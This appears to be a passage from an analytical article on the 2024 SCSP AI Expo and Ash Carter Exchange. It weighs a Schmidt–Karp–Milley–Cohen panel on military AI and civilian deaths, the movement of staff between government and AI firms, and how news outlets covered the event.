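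Two under secretaries of defence also spoke at the Exchange. Heidi Shyu, responsible for research, described how the Pentagon could now lend to small companies that lacked the money to expand. William LaPlante, responsible for buying weapons, said that allies' interest in jointly developing and producing them was "higher than it's ever been". SCSP had announced nineteen speakers for the Exchange in March, and at least six of them spoke at one event or the other: Shyu, LaPlante, Collins, Brown, Flournoy and Herrera.

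Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, was not on the March list. NewsUSA later named him among the officials who had spoken, but its article covers both events together and does not quote him. There appears to be no published record of what he said or which stage he spoke on.

### Moving staff between government and AI companies

On the second morning, policy executives from Google Public Sector, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed moving between government and industry, which all three had done. The panel's premise was that this movement is "vital for driving innovation" and for keeping the United States competitive.

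The moderator asked each of them to describe a moment when life had felt like a film. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, recalled translating for the president when Russia invaded Ukraine, before the CIA's reports came in. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, recalled reading a magazine article about nuclear hotlines and realising that it described his own job.

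Joshua Marcuse, head of strategic initiatives at Google Public Sector, said he had briefed a defence secretary in his gym shorts, but gave the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as his serious answer. He had led the work on the principles as executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, under Schmidt. Poulson writes that the board drew them up in response to the protests at Google over Maven. Google's cloud business hired Marcuse in mid-2020.

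Marcuse also made the panel's main practical argument, that companies could help by teaching officials how to buy something as complex as a language model. "It takes a really savvy customer to buy the right products," he said. Staff exchanges were one way to teach them. A Google engineer had spent four months with the Air Force, and a Marine lieutenant colonel was about to join Google for a year.

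There is a good case for bringing people who have built language models into government temporarily. An official who has never worked with a language model may pay too much for one, or be convinced by a demonstration of a model that fails in ordinary use. Someone who has built such systems knows what to ask. The government also struggles to match technology companies' salaries, so a temporary posting may be the only way to get some of these people.

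Poulson objects that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest, and that hardly anyone at the expo seemed to ask how to manage them. He calls it "a revolving door by design". An officer who learns from Google how to buy AI may come to prefer Google's products. Officials who hope for a job in the industry also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Marcuse said he would "definitely go back to government one day", and the panellists joked about which cabinet posts they would take.

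The panel was not exceptional in this respect. Palmieri's superior at the Pentagon, Radha Iyengar Plumb, had worked for both Meta and Google.

Poulson does not show that any of these people favoured a former or future employer. Federal ethics law covers the clearest cases by barring officials from decisions that affect their own finances or a company with which they are negotiating a job. It does much less about an officer who simply prefers Google's products after a year at the company. Spreading postings across competing companies and keeping returning staff away from contracts with their former hosts would reduce that risk, but Poulson mentions no such safeguards in the account of the panel.

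## The panel with Schmidt, Karp, Milley and Cohen, and the press coverage

The session that drew the most attention took place on the morning of 7 May. Schmidt spoke alongside Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir; Mark Milley, a retired general who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff until the previous autumn; and David Cohen, the deputy director of the CIA. Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC moderated. According to a photo caption in The Wire China, the panel was titled "The Future of Geopolitics and the Role of Innovation and Technology".

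Breaking Defense's *Can tech reduce civilian deaths in conflict?* (2024) places the panel at the Ash Carter Exchange, while GovCIO Media's *CIA* (2024) and Poulson treat it as part of the expo. It was probably an Exchange session that SCSP also promoted as an expo highlight. SCSP posted its video of the panel on 10 June, a month after Poulson's article, so the early accounts were written without it. These accounts rarely contradict one another, but they cover such different parts of the discussion that reading only one gives a poor idea of the whole.

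### Technology and civilian deaths

Gaza's health ministry had by then counted almost 35,000 deaths in the war with Israel. Karp told the audience that technology should be able to "reduce drastically" the number of civilians who die in war, and that getting the number as low as possible was "a tech problem". Cohen said autonomous weapons in Ukraine were already finding and hitting targets quite precisely, and he saw "a decent prospect" that future wars would not have the mass casualties of past ones. He conceded that Ukraine had used these weapons mostly in open country.

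Milley, the only combat veteran of the four, disagreed. He said the most dangerous misconception the American public could have was that "war is antiseptic and there's wonder weapons out there". About half the world's people live in cities, and the United Nations expects that share to reach two-thirds by the middle of the century. Milley expected armies to fight where people live, with "very high levels of collateral damage" however good their weapons.

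These positions are closer than they sound. A more accurate weapon can kill fewer bystanders per strike, but the total also depends on how many strikes there are, where they land and how many civilian deaths a commander will accept. Breaking Defense gave the example of Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. Israeli military insiders had told journalists in April that commanders defined legitimate targets very broadly, tolerated many civilian deaths and left little time for people to check the results. Better aim would not have changed those decisions, so Karp's "tech problem" is partly a problem of what commanders choose to allow.

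Schmidt was more guarded than Karp. He thought technology could lead to less war and fewer civilian casualties "when well executed", but said it would need rules. As he described it, the law requires a human to be in control, and a person could meet that requirement by sending a drone to search a "bounded and precise area" for certain kinds of lawful target and letting the software decide when it had found one. Breaking Defense noted that Pentagon policy is more nuanced. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves room for argument about how much judgment is enough.

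Schmidt expected his arrangement to work "until war speeds up". People already struggle to react in time to cyberattacks and incoming missiles, and AI will probably give them even less time. He admitted that nobody had good answers to this. A person with only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may have little choice but to trust it.

Milley predicted that about a third of the American military would be robotic within 10 to 15 years, with pilotless aircraft and crewless tanks. He also said that processing data faster than the enemy could be "potentially decisive". Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024) reported much the same forecast in July, after he repeated it at an Axios event.

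Cohen asked for "a little bit of humility" about what technology could do to protect people. Israel had some of the world's most advanced surveillance, but it had not prevented the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. This is in slight tension with his optimism about precise weapons, though it is easier for a drone to recognise a tank than for an intelligence agency to work out what an enemy intends. He also said that innovation had "shifted dramatically to the private sector", so the CIA needed closer ties with technology companies, which he found much more welcoming than before.

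Schmidt also said the rate of innovation in Ukraine was like nothing he had seen in his career, because lives were at stake. "War is the crucible for innovation," he said, according to GovCIO Media.

He also had a separate conversation with Daniel Kurtz-Phelan, the editor of *Foreign Affairs*. Poulson mentions the session without describing what they discussed, and it seems to have received no other coverage. That August, Schmidt and Milley published an article in the magazine arguing that the United States was not ready for a kind of warfare that had already arrived. According to *Why the U.S. isn’t ready for wars of the future* (Kelly, 2024), the article opens in Ukraine, with thousands of drones in the sky and AI helping soldiers find targets.

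### Karp on protest and deterrence

Karp said that Milley had fought "just to get Palantir implemented" in the military, and Milley replied, "It's true." Milley's past support for Palantir makes his doubts about what technology can do for civilians more telling. Karp also called Schmidt an ally from the years when working with the government was unpopular in Silicon Valley, and boasted, "I humiliated Google when they walked away from Maven."

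The harshest exchanges were about student protests against the war in Gaza. A week earlier, the New York police had arrested 109 protesters at Columbia University. Karp said that "the peace activists are actually the pro-war activists". When Sorkin asked him to explain, Karp argued that Hamas would keep fighting as long as it saw people in the West marching on its behalf, so the marches prolonged the war. He added that if his side lost the argument on campuses, "we will not be able to deploy any army in the West, ever".

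Karp offered no evidence that the protests had affected what Hamas did. His reasoning would also rule out protesting even a war that was plainly wrong, because almost any protest against a war might encourage the other side.

The accounts differ on one of Karp's most quoted lines. In Poulson's version, Karp told the protesters, "You are an infection inside of our society." Caroline Haskins covered the expo for the Guardian, and Slashdot's *Palantir's First-Ever AI Warfare Conference* excerpts her article. In those excerpts, the phrase refers to the protesters' views, which is less harsh, and Karp also calls those views a "pagan religion". Poulson's version is more convincing because it quotes the surrounding sentences, though Karp may have meant both.

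Karp argued more broadly for deterrence in an interview with Fox News at the expo, saying that the way to prevent a war with China was to build weapons that "scare the living F out of our adversaries" (Friden and Griffin, 2024, *How artificial intelligence is reshaping modern warfare*). He argued that the United States should first dominate in AI and then set rules to contain it, as he said it had done with nuclear weapons.

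The nuclear comparison gives Karp's argument little support. American dominance came before the rules, as he said, but did not produce them. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and proposed international control of atomic energy during that time, but the Soviet Union refused. The main treaties limiting the two countries' arsenals came decades later, when both had enough weapons to destroy each other.

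### Milley's comparison with the United States

Karp said that if the United States had suffered an attack like Israel's, "there would be a hole in the ground somewhere". Milley said that the roughly 1,200 deaths in Israel, scaled to the American population, would be equivalent to 50,000 to 100,000 dead in a morning, and he asked the audience to imagine the response.

Poulson checked the calculation by dividing the deaths by the population in which they occurred and multiplying by the population of the United States, about 333 million, then did the same for Gaza.

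| | Deaths | Population | Share killed | American equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 7 October 2023 | 1,200 | 9.56 million | 0.013% | about 42,000 |
| Gaza, to early May 2024 | 34,844 | 2 million | 1.7% | about 5.8 million |

Milley's range was therefore too high. It would be right only if Hamas had killed between about 1,400 and 2,900 people. The mistake barely weakens his immediate point, because 42,000 deaths would still be about fourteen times the toll of the 11 September 2001 attacks, after which the United States went to war.

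The second row is a bigger problem for Milley. If scaling by population is a fair way to understand Israel's loss, it is also a fair way to understand Gaza's, which is nearly 140 times as large by that measure. Both totals include fighters as well as civilians, and neither can establish whether a particular attack was lawful. Milley's comparison can explain why a country might respond with great force, but it cannot justify the response.

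Milley also said that before anyone became "self-righteous" about Israel, they should remember that the United States had "killed a lot of innocent people in Mosul, in Raqqa", two cities it helped retake from Islamic State in 2017. He added that it had destroyed 69 Japanese cities in the Second World War, not counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki. "We slaughtered people in massive numbers," he said.

Poulson took this as a defence of killing civilians. It was partly that, but Milley also said he felt "horrible for the innocent people in Gaza", and his remarks to the same audience about "wonder weapons" sound more like a warning. The defence is weak. American conduct in Raqqa may show that some of Israel's American critics are inconsistent, but the campaigns in Raqqa and Gaza could both have been wrong. The bombing of Japan came before the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the later rules against indiscriminate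 attacks, so it is a poor guide to what the law allows today.

### Poulson's questions about Gaza

About two hours later, the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds to support democratic groups abroad, held a panel on countering authoritarian influence online. Poulson asked the speakers what they thought of Karp and Milley's defence of American technology companies that support allied armies despite mass civilian deaths.

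Moira Whelan of the National Democratic Institute, which promotes democracy abroad, replied that she worked there partly because "I probably normally don't agree with tech companies". She did not address the war. Jared Ford, who held a similar post at the International Republican Institute, did not comment.

Poulson then asked whether companies such as Palantir should have to disclose the help they give armies that are plausibly committing genocide. Krzysztof Izdebski of the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Polish organisation, gave the fullest answer. He cited the Tshwane Principles, international guidelines on when governments may keep information secret for national security. He wanted contracts to be open "to the greatest extent, maybe not to the maximal extent", but did not say how this applied to Palantir. Only Priscilla Ruiz Guillen of Article 19, a free-speech organisation, mentioned Israel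 by name, and quickly moved on to military surveillance in Latin America.

The panel was about authoritarian influence and democratic values, so it was reasonable to ask how those values applied to an ally. But the wording of the questions made them hard to answer briefly, and the speakers may not have known what Palantir supplied to Israel. The Red Cross at least had its neutrality as a reason for declining to answer.

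### What the news outlets reported

Much of the ordinary news coverage ignored the panel. Reuters' *Legislative roadmap for AI is coming in weeks, Schumer says* was a few sentences long and called the expo only "an AI summit". FedScoop, which covers federal technology, named the event but also covered only Schumer's plans. This made sense for outlets following legislation, but their readers would have learned almost nothing about the expo.

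The Washington Times published previews of the expo. Its opening-day article relied on SCSP for the attendance figure, the headline speakers and the purpose of the event, and quoted nobody outside SCSP.

Fox News had the closest access to Palantir. Shannon Clark, who had led research and development there, showed the network's reporters four demonstrations. One was Maverick, software that gives an officer a list of targets, the order in which to deal with them and the weapon or other means to use on each. Clark said people still made the decisions, but work that had taken days or weeks now took minutes: "It's about speed." Schmidt voiced concern about this development on the panel, but Friden and Griffin did not mention his concern, and their article has nothing on civilian casualties. They also printed, without asking anyone else about it, Clark's claim that such technology would have helped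 shorten the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Their article wrongly calls the event the "second annual" expo. They may have confused it with the Exchange, which was in its second year. Fox used Karp's comments on protesters in a separate story, Fox Business' *Palantir CEO*. He called himself "a classic progressive" and said that people on the left had to challenge the protesters' ideas. The photographs of Karp in that story and the one of the panel in Breaking Defense are credited to "Getty Images for Palantir", which normally means that Palantir commissioned them.

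The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, sent a reporter to the hall and headlined the story "What Happened At America's Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair". Military-civil fusion is a Chinese national strategy, made a priority by Xi Jinping, in which universities and private companies are supposed to share technology with the military, and military research is supposed to help the civilian economy. American officials have cited the policy as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, since a chip sold to a Chinese company might end up in a weapon.

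The joke's comparison fits the expo's aims better than it fits the American system as a whole. SCSP wanted much the same cooperation, but the main difference is that American companies can refuse more freely. Google left Project Maven and kept its other business, while a Chinese company would find it much harder to turn down the Communist Party.

SCSP's publicity also appeared as news articles. NewsUSA, whose article on the expo supplied the June attendance figures, distributes promotional features that newspapers can print unchanged. Its *Exchange of Emerging Technology Ideas Draws a Crowd in Cambridge* (2024), about a later Ash Carter Exchange, appeared on a local newspaper's website. It summarises the speakers in turn and ends with the claim that the event's message "was clear". Such articles are useful for names and dates, but because they are advertising, they are not independent evidence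 that an event went well.

### The critical accounts

Haskins and Poulson wrote the most critical accounts, both in the first person. The Guardian's headline called the event Palantir's first AI warfare conference, and Slashdot repeated the label. Palantir was the lead sponsor and its chief executive was on the main panel, but it did not host the event. "Warfare" describes that panel and much of the hall, but not the Copyright Office, the fusion companies or the national laboratories' work on new materials. Editors usually write headlines, so the mistake may not have been Haskins's.

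Haskins also said she knew of only one other journalist covering the expo. This may be true, but it understates the coverage. Jennifer Griffin of Fox News interviewed Karp there, The Wire China photographed Palantir's demonstration, and Breaking Defense, GovCIO Media and FedScoop published reports. Few of these outlets asked the questions that interested Haskins, which may be why there seemed to be so few reporters.

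The two accounts are most worth reading for details the others left out. Poulson's account provides most of the printed record of Milley's comments on Japan, the applause when Karp said he had stood up to student protesters, and the Palantir manager who took a demonstration off the screen after a question about civilian harm. It also gives the population figures behind the scaling calculation, so anyone can repeat it.

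The critics' tone is a weakness because it may lose the trust of readers who do not already share their view. Poulson's headline refers to the "ongoing slaughter of Gazans", and Haskins wrote that by the end it felt as if "my life force had been completely sucked out of my body". The critics are also selective. Poulson reads Karp's vague remark about a "hole in the ground" as a prediction of a genocidal strike, which is one possible meaning, and omits Milley's argument with Karp about whether technology can spare civilians. Breaking Defense built its whole article around that argument, so the critics were not alone in taking civilian deaths seriously. The critics' quotations are more reliable than their descriptions of what the speakers meant.

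Neither SCSP nor Palantir seems to have published a reply to the two articles. Morgan Gress Johnson, who ran Palantir's communications with the US government, approached Poulson at the booth after hearing about the planned article. She gave Poulson a business card but would not comment on an Israeli newspaper's report that Israel's military intelligence directorate had rejected Palantir.

### Coverage of the 2025 expo

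Reporters covered the same themes again in 2025, with more attention to money and protest. Goldman (2025) described the event in Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* as "a kind of AI county fair" full of "soft lobbying". Schmidt told the audience that he would build a military around two layers of drones, one to watch and one to bomb, and that he wanted some government money to go to the companies making them, many of which were exhibiting. Protesters outside chanted "No tech for genocide" during his speech. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* focused on sales and opened with the army secretary, Dan Driscoll, asking companies to "become rich off selling to the United States Army".

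In *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions*, Poulson reports that Jessica Le Masurier of France 24 was removed after questioning Palantir on camera about a $30 million contract with the immigration authorities. Palantir staff then had guards remove Poulson and another journalist, Max Blumenthal, from the hall for filming her removal. SCSP maintained that filming without explicit permission broke the rules of attendance. Poulson and Blumenthal got back in by promising to ask before filming, but about an hour later guards removed Blumenthal permanently after he questioned a former head of Israeli military intelligence about civilian deaths in Gaza.
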